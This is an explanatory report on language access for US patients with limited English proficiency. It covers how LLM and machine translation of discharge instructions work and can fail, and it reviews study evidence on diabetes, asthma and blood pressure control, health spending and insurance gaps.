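# Evaluating LLM medical translation for patients with limited English proficiency: why language access matters and what the evidence shows

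## Limited English proficiency, written translation and language models

Limited English proficiency (LEP) means speaking, reading, writing or understanding English less than very well. More than 25 million people in the United States have LEP, and many of them go home from a hospital with medicine schedules and lists of warning signs printed in English, which they read poorly. Human translators can translate these documents, but they work slowly, and hospitals use them for only some of what clinicians write. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate a page into Spanish or Vietnamese in seconds. Researchers are now testing whether patients can safely act on these translations.

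### Counting people with LEP

The national count of people with LEP is based on self-assessment. The yearly American Community Survey asks whether each person speaks a language other than English at home, what the language is, and how well the person speaks English. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About Language Use in the U.S. Population* lists the four possible answers: "very well," "well," "not well," and "not at all." Analysts count everyone below "very well" as LEP, as explained in the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*. A person who speaks English "well" is therefore counted in the same category as a person who speaks none. Because one member of a household often fills in the form for everybody, some ratings are a relative's opinion rather than the person's own.

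*Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that about 28.5 million people aged five and over had limited English proficiency in 2024. The Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* gives 28.9 million for the same year, about 81 percent of them immigrants. For the 2025 survey, USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that 74.2 million people spoke another language at home and 63.1 percent of them spoke English "very well", which leaves roughly 27.4 million who did not. The number of people speaking another language at home rose by about a million between the two years, so the whole drop comes from how people rated their English. The totals alone don't show whether people's English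 improved, the mix of respondents changed, or the ratings became slightly more generous. The Migration Policy Institute's *Speakers of Languages Other than English in the United States* reports that the number of people who speak another language at home has tripled since 1980, while the share of all residents who are proficient in English has stayed near 92 percent.

*Language Barriers in Health Care* (Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 62 percent of adults with LEP speak Spanish, followed by Chinese (7 percent), Vietnamese (3 percent), Arabic (2 percent) and Tagalog (2 percent). About a quarter speak other languages. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) covers more than 500 languages and language groups. Even if a hospital could translate reliably into its patients' five most common languages, it would still have patients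 it could not serve.

The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how many of them need a translation. The Migration Policy Institute counts 1.6 million Vietnamese speakers and 1.1 million Hindi speakers. According to USAFacts, 44.4 percent of the Vietnamese speakers speak English "very well", compared with 85.2 percent of the Hindi speakers. That works out to roughly 890,000 Vietnamese speakers with LEP and 160,000 Hindi speakers with LEP.

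### Three measures, one patient

The Department of Justice defines LEP broadly, as having a primary language other than English and a limited ability to read, speak, write or understand English. Hospitals do not have patients' census answers and must rely on their own records. Twersky, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes* that electronic medical records, if they capture anything relevant, often hold only the patient's primary spoken language. Their review of 137 studies found inconsistent definitions of LEP. In practice, researchers mostly use self-rated English, the preferred or primary language in the record, or whether the patient needs an interpreter. Four invented patients show how much the results of these measures can differ.

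| Patient | Self-rated English | Language in the record | Needs an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks Vietnamese at home, rates his English "well", tells the front desk English is fine | LEP | English | Nobody asks for one |
| Speaks English "very well" but prefers Spanish when she is ill | Not LEP | Spanish | No |
| Speaks English "not well" and has a doctor who speaks Haitian Creole | LEP | Haitian Creole | No |
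| Speaks no English; her son registers her and answers in English | LEP | English | Yes |

A researcher using the record would place the Vietnamese speaker and the mother in the English-speaking comparison group, and would count the fluent Spanish speaker among the patients with a language barrier. Mistakes like these usually make the two groups look more alike than they are, so a study based on the record may understate a real gap. A researcher using interpreter requests would find only the mother. That method identifies only people who have already reached a clinic and have the most obvious difficulty.

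The patient and her Haitian Creole-speaking doctor have language concordance, meaning they share a language well enough to do without an interpreter, but she may still go home with written information in English. None of the three measures establishes whether a patient can read comfortably in any language, although written translation relies on this.

Newer papers often replace LEP with "non-English language preference", which describes patients with a recorded preference for care in a language other than English. The new term can obscure a change in what is being measured. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.3 million residents with non-English language preference. That figure looks very much like a census count of self-rated English under the newer name, since there is no national register of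 language preferences for medical care.

### Speech, leaflets and free text

Interpretation converts speech from one language to another, and translation does the same for written text. Most US hospitals can get an interpreter by phone but have a gap in written translation, according to Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*. Even if an interpreter explains a treatment plan thoroughly, a patient who wonders three days later whether to stop taking a tablet has only her memory of the conversation and written instructions she may not be able to read.

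Many record systems come with leaflets on common diagnoses, already translated into several languages, which a clinician can easily print. Taira and colleagues contrast one such leaflet, on respiratory infections, with an instruction to come to the eye clinic at 8 am on Thursday with records from another hospital. No publisher could have translated that instruction in advance, and emergency departments frequently have no way to request a translation on the spot. Patient-specific instructions like this are often the ones the patient has to act on.

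Discharge instructions, the written directions on medicines, follow-up and warning signs that a patient takes home, can combine template and free text. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, collected 34 sets that clinicians at Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families. The clinicians had built 27 entirely from templates, typed six as free text, and mixed the two in one. The researchers excluded repeats of the same template, so templates probably make up an even larger share of the instructions the hospital issues.

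Human translation is somewhat more practical when a hospital can translate a stable template once and reuse it. This helps less when each department keeps and edits its own templates, or when a clinician adds two lines about a particular child. Polished public leaflets are also easier to translate than hurried clinical prose, which matters when interpreting studies such as that of Anyaegbuna and colleagues, who tested LLMs on cancer education materials and vaccine information sheets.

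### What a professional translation involves

Hospitals usually handle written translation through a language services department, though arrangements vary. A clinician or clerk submits the English text, and the department gives it to a staff translator or, more often for less common languages, an outside agency. A qualified linguist translates it, and ideally a second one checks it. Someone then restores the layout, and the finished document goes back to the ward and into the record.

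Translation agencies commonly charge by the word, with a minimum fee per job and a surcharge for urgent work or languages with few translators. The Seattle instructions had a median length of 243 words and a maximum of 1,177. At an assumed 20 cents a word, instructions of median length would cost about $49 per language to translate, and the longest about $235. This is little compared with the price of a hospital stay, but it adds up over thousands of discharges, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues describe hospitals using professional translation selectively as a result.

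Time is probably the harder constraint. Martos and colleagues report that current systems might deliver a translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but more commonly need multiple days. Little of that time is spent typing, because jobs wait in a queue, the only available Somali translator may work for several hospitals, and requests for evening discharges arrive after the office has closed. Clinicians also tend to finish the instructions just before the patient leaves, and any late change to a dose means another round of translation. Layout errors can also make a document unreadable. When Taira and colleagues first prepared worksheets in machine-translated Farsi, which runs from right to left, the text came out left to right and their volunteer could not read it.

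Taira and colleagues recommended giving patients the English discharge sheet, having an interpreter go through it aloud, and asking patients to repeat the plan back. They also observed that many clinicians used Google Translate instead.

### How an LLM translates

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing in many languages. They then train it further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it produces what a user asked for.

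To translate a discharge sheet, the clinician sends the model a request and the English text. Software splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come first in the translation. The software picks one, usually a likely one and often with some randomness, and adds it to the translation. The process repeats for each following token until the model produces an end marker. Each choice depends on the request, the whole English source and the translation so far. Many newer models can draft and revise before giving a final answer, but they revise by the same prediction process, so the revision is not an independent check against the source.

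Dedicated translation systems, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Translator or the version of Google Translate that Taira's team tested, are also neural networks and also build a sentence piece by piece. The difference is mostly in the training. Developers train a dedicated system chiefly on pairs of texts, an original beside its translation, and it does one job. (The distinction has blurred as companies put LLMs inside their translation products, so an evaluator needs the exact product and version.)

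At Seattle Children's, Martos and colleagues adapted Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, by supplying it with professionally translated hospital documents: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Simplified Chinese. Bilingual staff then compared translations from the adapted and original systems without knowing which was which, and only the Vietnamese had improved. The vendor had not enabled adaptation for Somali.

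A clinician can tell an LLM how to translate, for example by asking for Spanish that an adult with six years of schooling can follow, in the polite form of address, with each medicine's English name kept in brackets to match the bottle. This is an advantage because many instructions are hard to read in English, but it also makes the output harder to judge. Simplifying involves deciding what to leave out, and a reviewer comparing the translation with the source can't always tell a helpful simplification from a lost warning.

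The most discussed concern about LLM translation is hallucination, in which the model makes up content. An LLM can add a plausible precaution that the doctor never wrote, or expand an ambiguous abbreviation into the wrong instruction, in fluent Spanish. Informatics leaders at Seattle Children's strongly preferred a dedicated translation system for this reason. The language services team also preferred that system's output after a preliminary trial, but the trial covered only two instructions per language, too few to show much about either technology.

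Dedicated translation systems also make fluent mistakes. In Taira and colleagues' 2019 and 2020 tests, Google Translate rendered a warning about Coumadin, a blood thinner, in Chinese as advice to stop taking soybean. A patient who followed that advice would have kept taking a drug whose level was already too high. Readers are wary of garbled text, but a fluent sentence about soybean might only puzzle them, and a fluent sentence with the wrong dose would not even seem odd.

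Both technologies depend on how much text exists in a language. Anyaegbuna and colleagues classify a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent. Vietnamese is high-resource, while Haitian Creole, which about a million people speak at home in the United States, is low-resource. A general model may also fail to translate at all. In the same study, two of 704 translations failed because of content filtering, probably triggered by anatomical or disease-related terms. That rate is low, but a hospital would need a plan for when this happens.

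### The evaluator's questions

Physicians are adopting AI translation while research on it continues. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey in which 57 percent of U.S. physicians already used AI translation or planned to adopt it within a year.

A careful evaluator would first establish how much worse patients with LEP fare, and in which parts of their care. The evaluator would then ask whether written translation addresses those problems, since a patient who has no insurance or cannot get an appointment gains little from a well-translated sheet. If it does, the evaluator has to establish whether the output is accurate and safe, separately for each language and kind of text. Somebody then has to decide who checks the translation before the patient sees it, a choice that federal rules on human review already constrain. Finally, the evaluator would measure whether patients who receive the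 translation understand their care better and stay healthier, because even a perfect accuracy score would not show this.

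## Diabetes, asthma and blood pressure control

Papers on medical translation often begin by stating that patients with LEP have worse disease control. Control means that a measurement, such as a blood test result or a symptom score, is on the healthy side of a threshold. Diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure are sensible conditions in which to look for the effect of a language barrier, because patients treat themselves nearly every day and see a doctor only a few times a year.

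The evidence supports the claim reasonably well for diabetes. For asthma, the results mostly agree, but the closest studies included very few patients with LEP. For blood pressure, the results conflict. Twersky and colleagues found poorer outcomes overall across the studies they reviewed, though most of these measured people only once, and many were small or covered a single language group or region.

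### Diabetes

The usual measure of diabetes control is HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, so a patient can't improve it much by being careful the day before an appointment. A common target is 7 percent or below, and researchers often count anything above 9 percent as poor control.

Several of the main studies took place at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which provides both insurance and care and has interpreters at its clinics. Because every patient there has coverage, researchers are less likely to mistake the effects of being uninsured for the effects of speaking little English. In 2005 and 2006, the Diabetes Study of Northern California (DISTANCE) surveyed Kaiser members with diabetes. UCSF (2010) said the study's language findings were the first to link language barriers with worse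 diabetes outcomes.

The DISTANCE researchers counted Latino patients as having LEP if they "usually" or "often" had difficulty understanding or speaking English. They also asked how well each patient's doctor spoke the patient's language without an interpreter. Then they looked up each patient's most recent HbA1c.

LEP on its own made little difference to blood sugar control. HbA1c was above 9 percent in 21 percent of the Latino patients with LEP, 18 percent of the Latino patients who spoke English, and 10 percent of the white patients. The doctor's Spanish mattered more. Among patients with LEP, blood sugar was poorly controlled in 27.8 percent of those whose doctor spoke Spanish poorly or not at all, compared with 16.1 percent of those whose doctor spoke it well.

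Researchers usually report a comparison like this as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by another's. If 20 of 100 patients have poor control, the odds of poor control are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After the DISTANCE team adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, years with diabetes and pharmacy benefits, the odds ratio for poor control associated with having a doctor who did not speak Spanish well was 1.98. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.03 to 3.80.

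The odds ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a risk of poor control about 1.8 times as high, or 9 more patients in every 100. For a patient with average characteristics and a Spanish-speaking doctor, the researchers' model gave an 11.8 percent chance of poor control, which is odds of 0.118/0.882, or about 0.134. Multiplying by 1.98 gives odds of 0.265, or a probability of 20.9 percent (0.265/1.265). The same arithmetic gives 12 and 34 percent for the two ends of the confidence interval, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly triple the risk.

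The estimate is this imprecise because it depends on so few people. Only 252 of the 510 patients with LEP answered the question about their doctor's language, and the percentages work out to 32 patients with poor control in one group and 22 in the other. When the researchers widened the definition of LEP to include people who "sometimes" had difficulty with English, the results were similar but no longer statistically significant. They also had no data on who used an interpreter, and patients who have a Spanish-speaking doctor may differ in other ways from those who don't.

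Parker, Fernández and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Patient-Physician Language Concordance and Glycemic Control for Limited-English Proficiency Latinos*, dealt with part of this problem by following patients who changed doctors. They found 1,605 Latino adults with diabetes at Kaiser who preferred Spanish and switched primary care doctor between 2007 and 2013. Their method, called difference-in-differences, goes like this (the percentages are invented):

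1. Take the patients who moved from an English-only doctor to a Spanish-speaking one, and compare the share with HbA1c below 8 percent before and after the switch. Say it rises from 50 to 64 percent, a gain of 14 points.
2. Do the same for patients who moved from one English-only doctor to another. Say their share rises from 52 to 56 percent, a gain of 4 points.
3. Subtract the second gain from the first. The remaining 10 points are the estimated effect of gaining a doctor who speaks Spanish.

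The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups alike, such as a new drug adopted across Kaiser or the review that any new doctor might give old prescriptions. Stable differences between the groups, such as years of schooling, mostly drop out too, because each group is compared with its own baseline. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had gained a Spanish-speaking doctor. A patient who seeks out a Spanish-speaking doctor because she has just resolved to take her diabetes seriously would violate that assumption, since she might have improved anyway.

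The actual estimate was also 10 percentage points, with an interval of 2 to 17. The share of patients with HbA1c above 9 percent fell by 4 points relative to the comparison group, but the interval ran from a 10-point fall to a 2-point rise. Patients who switched from a Spanish-speaking doctor to an English-only one did not get worse on any measure, and the share with well-controlled LDL cholesterol rose by 15 points. If a shared language produced the whole improvement, losing it should have made some measures worse. Perhaps patients keep what they learned from the earlier doctor, or perhaps some of the 10-point improvement came from whatever prompted patients to switch to a Spanish-speaking doctor.

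Even so, this is probably the best evidence that language itself affects diabetes control. It is weaker than a randomized trial because nobody assigned these patients to their doctors. *Physician–Patient Language Discordance and Poor Health Outcomes* (Cano-Ibáñez, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly lists it as a randomized trial.

*Adherence to Newly Prescribed Diabetes Medications Among Insured Latino and White Patients* (Fernández, Quan and colleagues, 2017) found no sign in Kaiser's pharmacy records that patients take their medicines more reliably when they can talk to their doctor. Better adherence would have been an obvious explanation for both Kaiser results. The study followed 30,838 patients with new prescriptions for up to two years and called adherence inadequate if a patient lacked a supply of the medicine for at least 20 percent of that time. For diabetes pills, adherence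 was inadequate in 60.2 percent of Latino patients with LEP, 51.7 percent of English-speaking Latino patients and 37.5 percent of white patients. About half the patients with LEP had a doctor who reported being highly fluent in Spanish, and their adherence was no better than that of the other patients with LEP.

After adjustment, patients with LEP were 11 to 17 percent more likely to be non-adherent than English-speaking Latino patients, depending on the measure. The adherence gap between English-speaking Latino patients and white patients was larger. Non-adherence also began early, with 32.2 percent of patients with LEP either never collecting the new pills or collecting them only once.

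Spanish-speaking doctors could improve patients' blood sugar without improving measured adherence, because pharmacy records show whether patients picked up their tablets, but not what they ate, whether they exercised or when they took the tablets. Fernández and colleagues also suggest that doctors may hold back from starting or increasing a medicine when they aren't sure what the patient already takes. A doctor who can find this out in Spanish might treat more aggressively, which could lower HbA1c even if patients collected their prescriptions no more often than before. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

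Kaiser's Latino members with diabetes are insured, and most are of Mexican ancestry. Müller, Holman and colleagues (2025) studied a wider group in *Use of Antihyperglycemic Medications Among US People with Limited English Proficiency*. They analyzed data from 2003 to 2018 on 4,666 adults with diabetes in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines a representative sample of U.S. residents. They counted people as having LEP if they chose a Spanish interview or asked for an interpreter. Those who asked for an interpreter would mostly have spoken languages other than Spanish.

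Among people taking diabetes medicines, the odds of an HbA1c above 7 percent were 1.6 times as high in the Spanish group as among English speakers (interval 1.2 to 2.1), and 1.8 times as high in the interpreter group (1.1 to 2.8). Because an HbA1c above 7 percent is so common, these odds ratios overstate the difference in risk by more than the DISTANCE figure did. If 40 percent of English speakers were above that level, an odds ratio of 1.8 would put the interpreter group at about 55 percent.

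That second result is one of the few for languages other than Spanish, but only 200 people asked for an interpreter. Cantonese and Haitian Creole speakers would have been grouped together, so we can't tell from these data whether both fared badly. The groups mostly used the same types of medicine, except for insulin, where the adjusted odds of use were 0.6 for the Spanish group. Müller and colleagues also report that the gap in control shrank among people on newer drugs, but the interval for the interpreter group on those drugs was 0.3 to 3.5, which is too wide to distinguish a smaller gap from a lack of data.

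The few studies before DISTANCE that looked directly at language and blood sugar found no link between them. Hacker, Choi and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Services on Utilization and Clinical Outcomes*, followed 1,425 patients with LEP at a public health system in Massachusetts, most of whom spoke Portuguese, Haitian Creole or Spanish. They grouped patients by how many of their visits involved an interpreter or a doctor who spoke their language, then checked HbA1c over the next six months. After adjustment, HbA1c also did not differ significantly between the groups.

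This null result is weak evidence against the Kaiser findings because patients with more illnesses were more likely to get an interpreter, which would tend to hide any benefit. Thirty-one percent of the patients had no record of either an interpreter or a doctor who spoke their language at any visit, even though the system offers trained interpreters in 75 languages.

*Influence of Language and Physician–Patient Racial Concordance on Diabetes Control* (Fernández-Ortega, Castro-Porras and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 data from three California clinic networks that had hired doctors from Mexico under a state program. Diabetes was poorly controlled (HbA1c of 9 percent or more) in 27.0 percent of follow-up visits with the Mexican doctors and 33.6 percent of those with other doctors, but the results differed by network. In the largest network, the figures were 24.4 and 36.8 percent. In another,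 poor control was more common in visits with the Mexican doctors (52.7 against 28.7 percent), though they had only 74 follow-up visits there. In the third, the Mexican doctors handled all but one of the visits, so the two groups could not be compared.

The researchers adjusted only for the clinic. They counted visits rather than patients, so a patient with six visits could count six times. A doctor's nationality is also a poor measure of language, since some of the other doctors may speak fluent Spanish.

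Cano-Ibáñez and colleagues (2021) reviewed 15 studies of doctors' language across several areas of medicine. Eight found at least one worse outcome when doctor and patient did not share a language, five found no association, and two found the reverse. The diabetes studies all favored a shared language. However, this count gives a diabetes study of 55 patients the same weight as a study of 44,983.

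### Asthma

Asthma has no equivalent of HbA1c, so researchers rely largely on what patients report. The Asthma Control Questionnaire asks about the past week, including night waking, breathlessness and rescue inhaler use. The score is an average from 0 to 6, where higher is worse and 1.5 or more generally means poor control. A change of half a point is about the smallest that patients notice.

Wisnivesky, Kattan and colleagues (2009) interviewed 318 adults with persistent asthma from two inner-city clinics over three months for *Assessing the Relationship Between Language Proficiency and Asthma Morbidity Among Inner-City Asthmatics*. Only 57 had LEP, all of them Hispanic. *Determinants of Asthma Morbidity Among Inner-City Populations* (Wisnivesky, 2008) reports that average scores after three months were about 3.6 for this group, 2.8 for Hispanic patients proficient in English and 2.6 for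 non-Hispanic patients. Asthma was badly controlled in all three groups and noticeably worse in the patients with LEP. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

About 35 percent of the patients with LEP had an emergency visit or hospital stay, compared with 18 percent of non-Hispanic patients. That is about twice the rate, but according to *Inner-city Hispanic adults with limited English proficiency have poorer asthma control*, a summary from AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the work, patients with LEP were 4.4 times more likely to have one. The larger figure is probably an adjusted odds ratio reworded as "times more likely." It also rests on few patients, since 35 percent of 57 is only 20 people.

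The standard preventive treatment for asthma is an inhaled corticosteroid, which patients need to take regularly even when they feel well. Among patients with LEP, 69 percent worried about its side effects and 46 percent about becoming addicted to it, compared with 51 and 31 percent of English-proficient Hispanic patients. Only 56 percent of those with LEP felt confident that they could control their asthma, compared with 76 percent of the English-proficient group. The two groups differed less in their beliefs about the disease itself. For instance, 47 percent of those with LEP and 42 percent of those without thought they had asthma only when they had symptoms. A clear explanation in Spanish might ease the worry about addiction, but it may do less to correct this mistaken belief about asthma, since patients who can already read English leaflets seem to hold it nearly as often.

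The second cohort, in *The association between language proficiency and outcomes of elderly patients with asthma* (2012), included 268 older adults at clinics in New York City and Chicago. The roughly 38 patients with LEP had worse asthma control, more hospital stays, poorer quality of life and lower adherence, and the pattern was similar after adjustment. Seeing the same result in a different group of patients supports the finding, but the two cohorts together include fewer than 100 people with LEP, all Hispanic patients at city clinics.

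In a much larger 2025 study, summarized in EMJ's *Language Barriers Lead to Worse Asthma Control*, Henao and colleagues used health records to compare 26,833 English-speaking patients with 769 whose recorded language preference was not English. The odds of uncontrolled asthma were 4.3 times as high in the non-English group (interval 2.61 to 7.09). This study measured asthma control with a different questionnaire, the Asthma Control Test.

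This strong association may partly reflect who was tested. English-speaking patients were more likely to have a test score in their records, and if clinicians gave the questionnaire to other patients mainly when they looked unwell, the comparison would exaggerate the gap. Lung function measurements give some independent support. In one second, the non-English group could blow out an average of 70.7 percent of the expected volume, compared with 78.4 percent for English speakers. But the breathing test also depends somewhat on language, since a technician has to coach the patient to blow hard and keep going.

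For children, the language that matters is usually the parent's. Children's National's *Caregiver language preference is associated with asthma outcomes* describes a study in which children whose caregivers preferred a language other than English used emergency, hospital and intensive care for asthma more. In a California survey, *Socio-demographics and asthma prevalence, management, and outcomes among children*, parents' English proficiency was linked to emergency visits and missed school, but not to whether the child had an asthma attack in the past year. This is consistent with language affecting how families handle attacks more than how often attacks happen, though parents' reports can't establish this.

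An asthma action plan is a written sheet that tells a family which medicines to give as symptoms worsen and when to seek help. In a small study described by MDedge, researchers surveyed 107 Latino caregivers in an emergency department. Of those proficient in English, 64 percent said they used such a plan. The share was lower among the 51 caregivers with LEP. Because the survey covered only families who came to an emergency department, its figures may not apply to families who manage asthma well at home.

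### Blood pressure

Studies of blood pressure control usually focus on the first of the two numbers in a reading, systolic pressure, which is the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats. The Kaiser researchers counted a systolic pressure above 140 millimeters of mercury as poor control, in line with guidelines at the time.

In one national survey, people with LEP had higher odds of poorly controlled blood pressure (odds ratio 1.47, interval 1.07 to 2.03). If 20 percent of English speakers had poor control, this odds ratio would mean that about 27 percent of people with LEP did too. But at a group of clinics in Minnesota, patients with LEP met their blood pressure targets more often than English speakers did.

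Kaiser's patients with LEP show no disadvantage either. *Language Barriers and LDL-C/SBP Control Among Latinos With Diabetes* (2018) covers largely the same patients as the DISTANCE study of blood sugar. Systolic pressure was too high in 16.7 percent of Latino patients with LEP, 20.0 percent of English-speaking Latino patients and 21.7 percent of white patients. The difference between the two Latino groups was not statistically significant, and whether the doctor spoke Spanish made no difference. Patients with LEP had better control of LDL cholesterol than English-speaking Latino patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 for poor control. Parker and colleagues also found no significant change in blood pressure when patients switched doctors.

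Language mattered for blood sugar but not for blood pressure in the same clinics. The researchers suggest this is because blood pressure depends mainly on taking the right tablets, while blood sugar also depends on food, exercise and sometimes insulin, which take much more explaining. A doctor working through an interpreter may explain the prescription but never discuss a patient's fear that insulin causes blindness.

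That explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the pharmacy data. Patients with LEP are less likely to keep taking new diabetes tablets, so if control depends on taking tablets, we would expect their blood pressure to be worse too. Perhaps they take blood pressure medicines more reliably, or perhaps they started out healthier. The cholesterol data give some support to the second possibility, since patients with LEP had better cholesterol even though fewer of them received cholesterol-lowering medicines. Recent immigrants may still have healthier diets than people who have lived in the United States for decades, and this advantage could conceal the effect of a language barrier.

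Small samples account for some of the other null results. Twersky and colleagues include a study of a pharmacist-run heart-risk clinic that found no significant difference between patients with LEP and other patients, but the study had only nine patients with LEP.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from which patients the studies include. NHANES reaches people who seldom see a doctor, while clinic studies include only patients who turn up. In the diabetes sample that Müller and colleagues analyzed, 36.9 percent of the Spanish group had no health insurance, compared with 8.0 percent of English speakers, whereas everyone at Kaiser was insured. One would therefore expect larger gaps in a national survey than in a well-run clinic, and the blood pressure results fit this pattern.

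Both kinds of study also leave out some patients. The Kaiser blood pressure analysis excluded those with no recent test, and the paper acknowledges that they may be especially vulnerable to language barriers. Müller and colleagues could include only people who had been told by a doctor that they had diabetes, and they cite evidence that undiagnosed diabetes is more common among people with LEP. If the worst-off patients are left out, the gap will look smaller than it is.

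The studies also disagree about who has LEP.

| Study | Who counted as having LEP | Number with LEP |
|---|---|---|
| DISTANCE, blood sugar | "Usually" or "often" has difficulty with English | 510 |
| Fernández and colleagues | Latino patients with Spanish as the preferred language in the record | 3,205 |
| Müller and colleagues | Chose a Spanish interview or asked for an interpreter | 865 |
| Hacker and colleagues | Preferred a language other than English at registration | 1,425 |

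These definitions can greatly change the size of the LEP group. In the Kaiser blood pressure analysis, 542 Latino patients "usually" or "often" had difficulty with English, and another 598 "sometimes" did. Counting the "sometimes" patients as LEP would have more than doubled the group. Those patients presumably managed fairly well in English, so including them would have diluted any measured harm from a serious language barrier.

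Bilingual doctors can eliminate the gap. In DISTANCE, patients with LEP whose doctors spoke Spanish well had about the same odds of poor blood sugar control as English-speaking Latino patients (odds ratio 0.89), while those whose doctors did not had higher odds (odds ratio 1.76). A study of a clinic full of Spanish-speaking doctors would therefore probably find no gap, and readers might conclude that language doesn't matter. This seems to be why an earlier study of managed-care patients found no difference in blood sugar by preferred language, since most of its Spanish-speaking patients had Spanish-speaking doctors.

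Results also depend on which factors are adjusted for. In the national diabetes data, the Spanish group at first appeared less likely to take any diabetes medicine, with an odds ratio of 0.7. Adjustment brought this to 1.0, mostly because of income and insurance. The gap in HbA1c remained after adjustment, shrinking slightly from 1.8 to 1.6 for the Spanish group and growing from 1.5 to 1.8 for the interpreter group.

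Adjustment can also remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. Müller and colleagues adjusted for how often people had seen a health professional in the past year. If people with LEP make fewer visits because of the language barrier, and their diabetes gets worse as a result, that adjustment removes some of the harm from the estimate. Fernández and colleagues handled this more carefully in their adherence study, drawing a diagram of what they thought caused what before they ran the analysis. They treated age, sex and neighborhood poverty as factors to adjust for, and depression and out-of-pocket costs as possible steps between the language barrier and missed medicine. Patients with LEP had poorer adherence whether or not the analysis also adjusted for depression and costs.

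## Outpatient visits, spending and insurance

People with LEP tend to have worse control of diabetes and asthma, yet national surveys show that they see doctors less often than other people do, and that they and their insurers spend much less on their care. A few studies of patients who already had insurance and a clinic show the reverse.

### Spending and visits

*Health Care Spending And Use Among Hispanic Adults* (Himmelstein et al., 2021) provides the fullest national figures. It uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which collects information about medical care from a representative sample of U.S. residents and checks it with doctors and pharmacies. MEPS spending figures include payments by both insurers and patients.

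Using data from 2014 to 2018, the researchers compared 17,776 Hispanic adults with LEP, 14,936 Hispanic adults proficient in English, and 87,834 non-Hispanic adults proficient in English. They counted anyone who took any part of the interview in Spanish as having LEP. They excluded the 1,137 people who answered in another language, so the results don't cover patients who needed Vietnamese or Haitian Creole, for example.

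| Average per person per year | Hispanic, LEP | Hispanic, English-proficient | Non-Hispanic, English-proficient | Adjusted gap between the two Hispanic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $3,144 | $4,238 | $6,667 | $1,463 |
| Outpatient visits | 3.45 | 5.19 | 7.77 | 1.81 |
| Emergency visits | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Days in hospital | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Prescriptions | 7.38 | 8.26 | 13.57 | 3.04 |

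The raw difference in spending between the two Hispanic groups was $1,094, which grew to $1,463, or 35 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, income, education, region and self-rated health. The gap probably grew because the group with LEP was about three years older and more likely to report fair or poor health, which both normally go with higher spending. A few very large bills can make an ordinary confidence interval misleadingly narrow, so the researchers used a stricter 98 percent interval, which ran from $1,030 to $1,897. The adjusted gap between the group with LEP and non-Hispanic adults was $2,802, or 42 percent.

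The comparison within the Hispanic population comes closer to isolating the effect of language, but 78 percent of the group with LEP were born abroad, compared with 31 percent of the English-proficient group, and the model did not adjust for this. It also did not adjust for insurance, although 34 percent of the group with LEP were uninsured, compared with 14 percent of the English-proficient group. Himmelstein and colleagues got similar results when they added insurance in a separate analysis, and also when they redefined LEP as speaking English less than "very well."

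After adjustment, the spending gap between Hispanic adults with LEP and non-Hispanic adults widened by $1,596 from 1999–2000 to 2017–18, while the gap between Hispanic adults with and without LEP did not change significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that federal language-access rules have fallen short.

The gap hardly changed in proportional terms, though. Spending on adults with LEP was 48 percent of spending on non-Hispanic adults at the start ($1,974 against $4,130) and 49 percent at the end ($3,499 against $7,107), adjusted for inflation but not for differences between the groups. The dollar gap grew because spending on both groups rose at about the same rate from different starting levels. That is still a poor result for two decades of language-access policy, but it doesn't mean that patients with LEP were falling further behind.

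### Insurance and a usual source of care

*How Race Ethnicity, Immigration Status and Language Affect Health Insurance*, an analysis from before the Affordable Care Act (ACA), reports that 33 percent of low-income Latino citizens who spoke English were uninsured, compared with 28 percent of their white counterparts. The share was far higher among Latinos who were not citizens or mainly spoke Spanish. The ACA, passed in 2010, expanded public insurance for people with low incomes and subsidized private insurance, but excluded undocumented immigrants.

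Coverage improved after the law took effect, but large gaps remained. *The Role of Limited English Proficiency and Access to Health Insurance* (Foiles Sifuentes, Robledo Cornejo and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the 2016 MEPS. Among adults under 65, 46 percent of Spanish speakers with LEP had no insurance, compared with 17 percent of people with LEP who spoke other languages and 8 percent of people who spoke only English. The figure for Spanish speakers is higher than the 34 percent in the previous study partly because it excludes people 65 and older, nearly all of whom have public insurance through Medicare. This study also defined LEP more strictly, counting only people who spoke English "not well" or "not at all."

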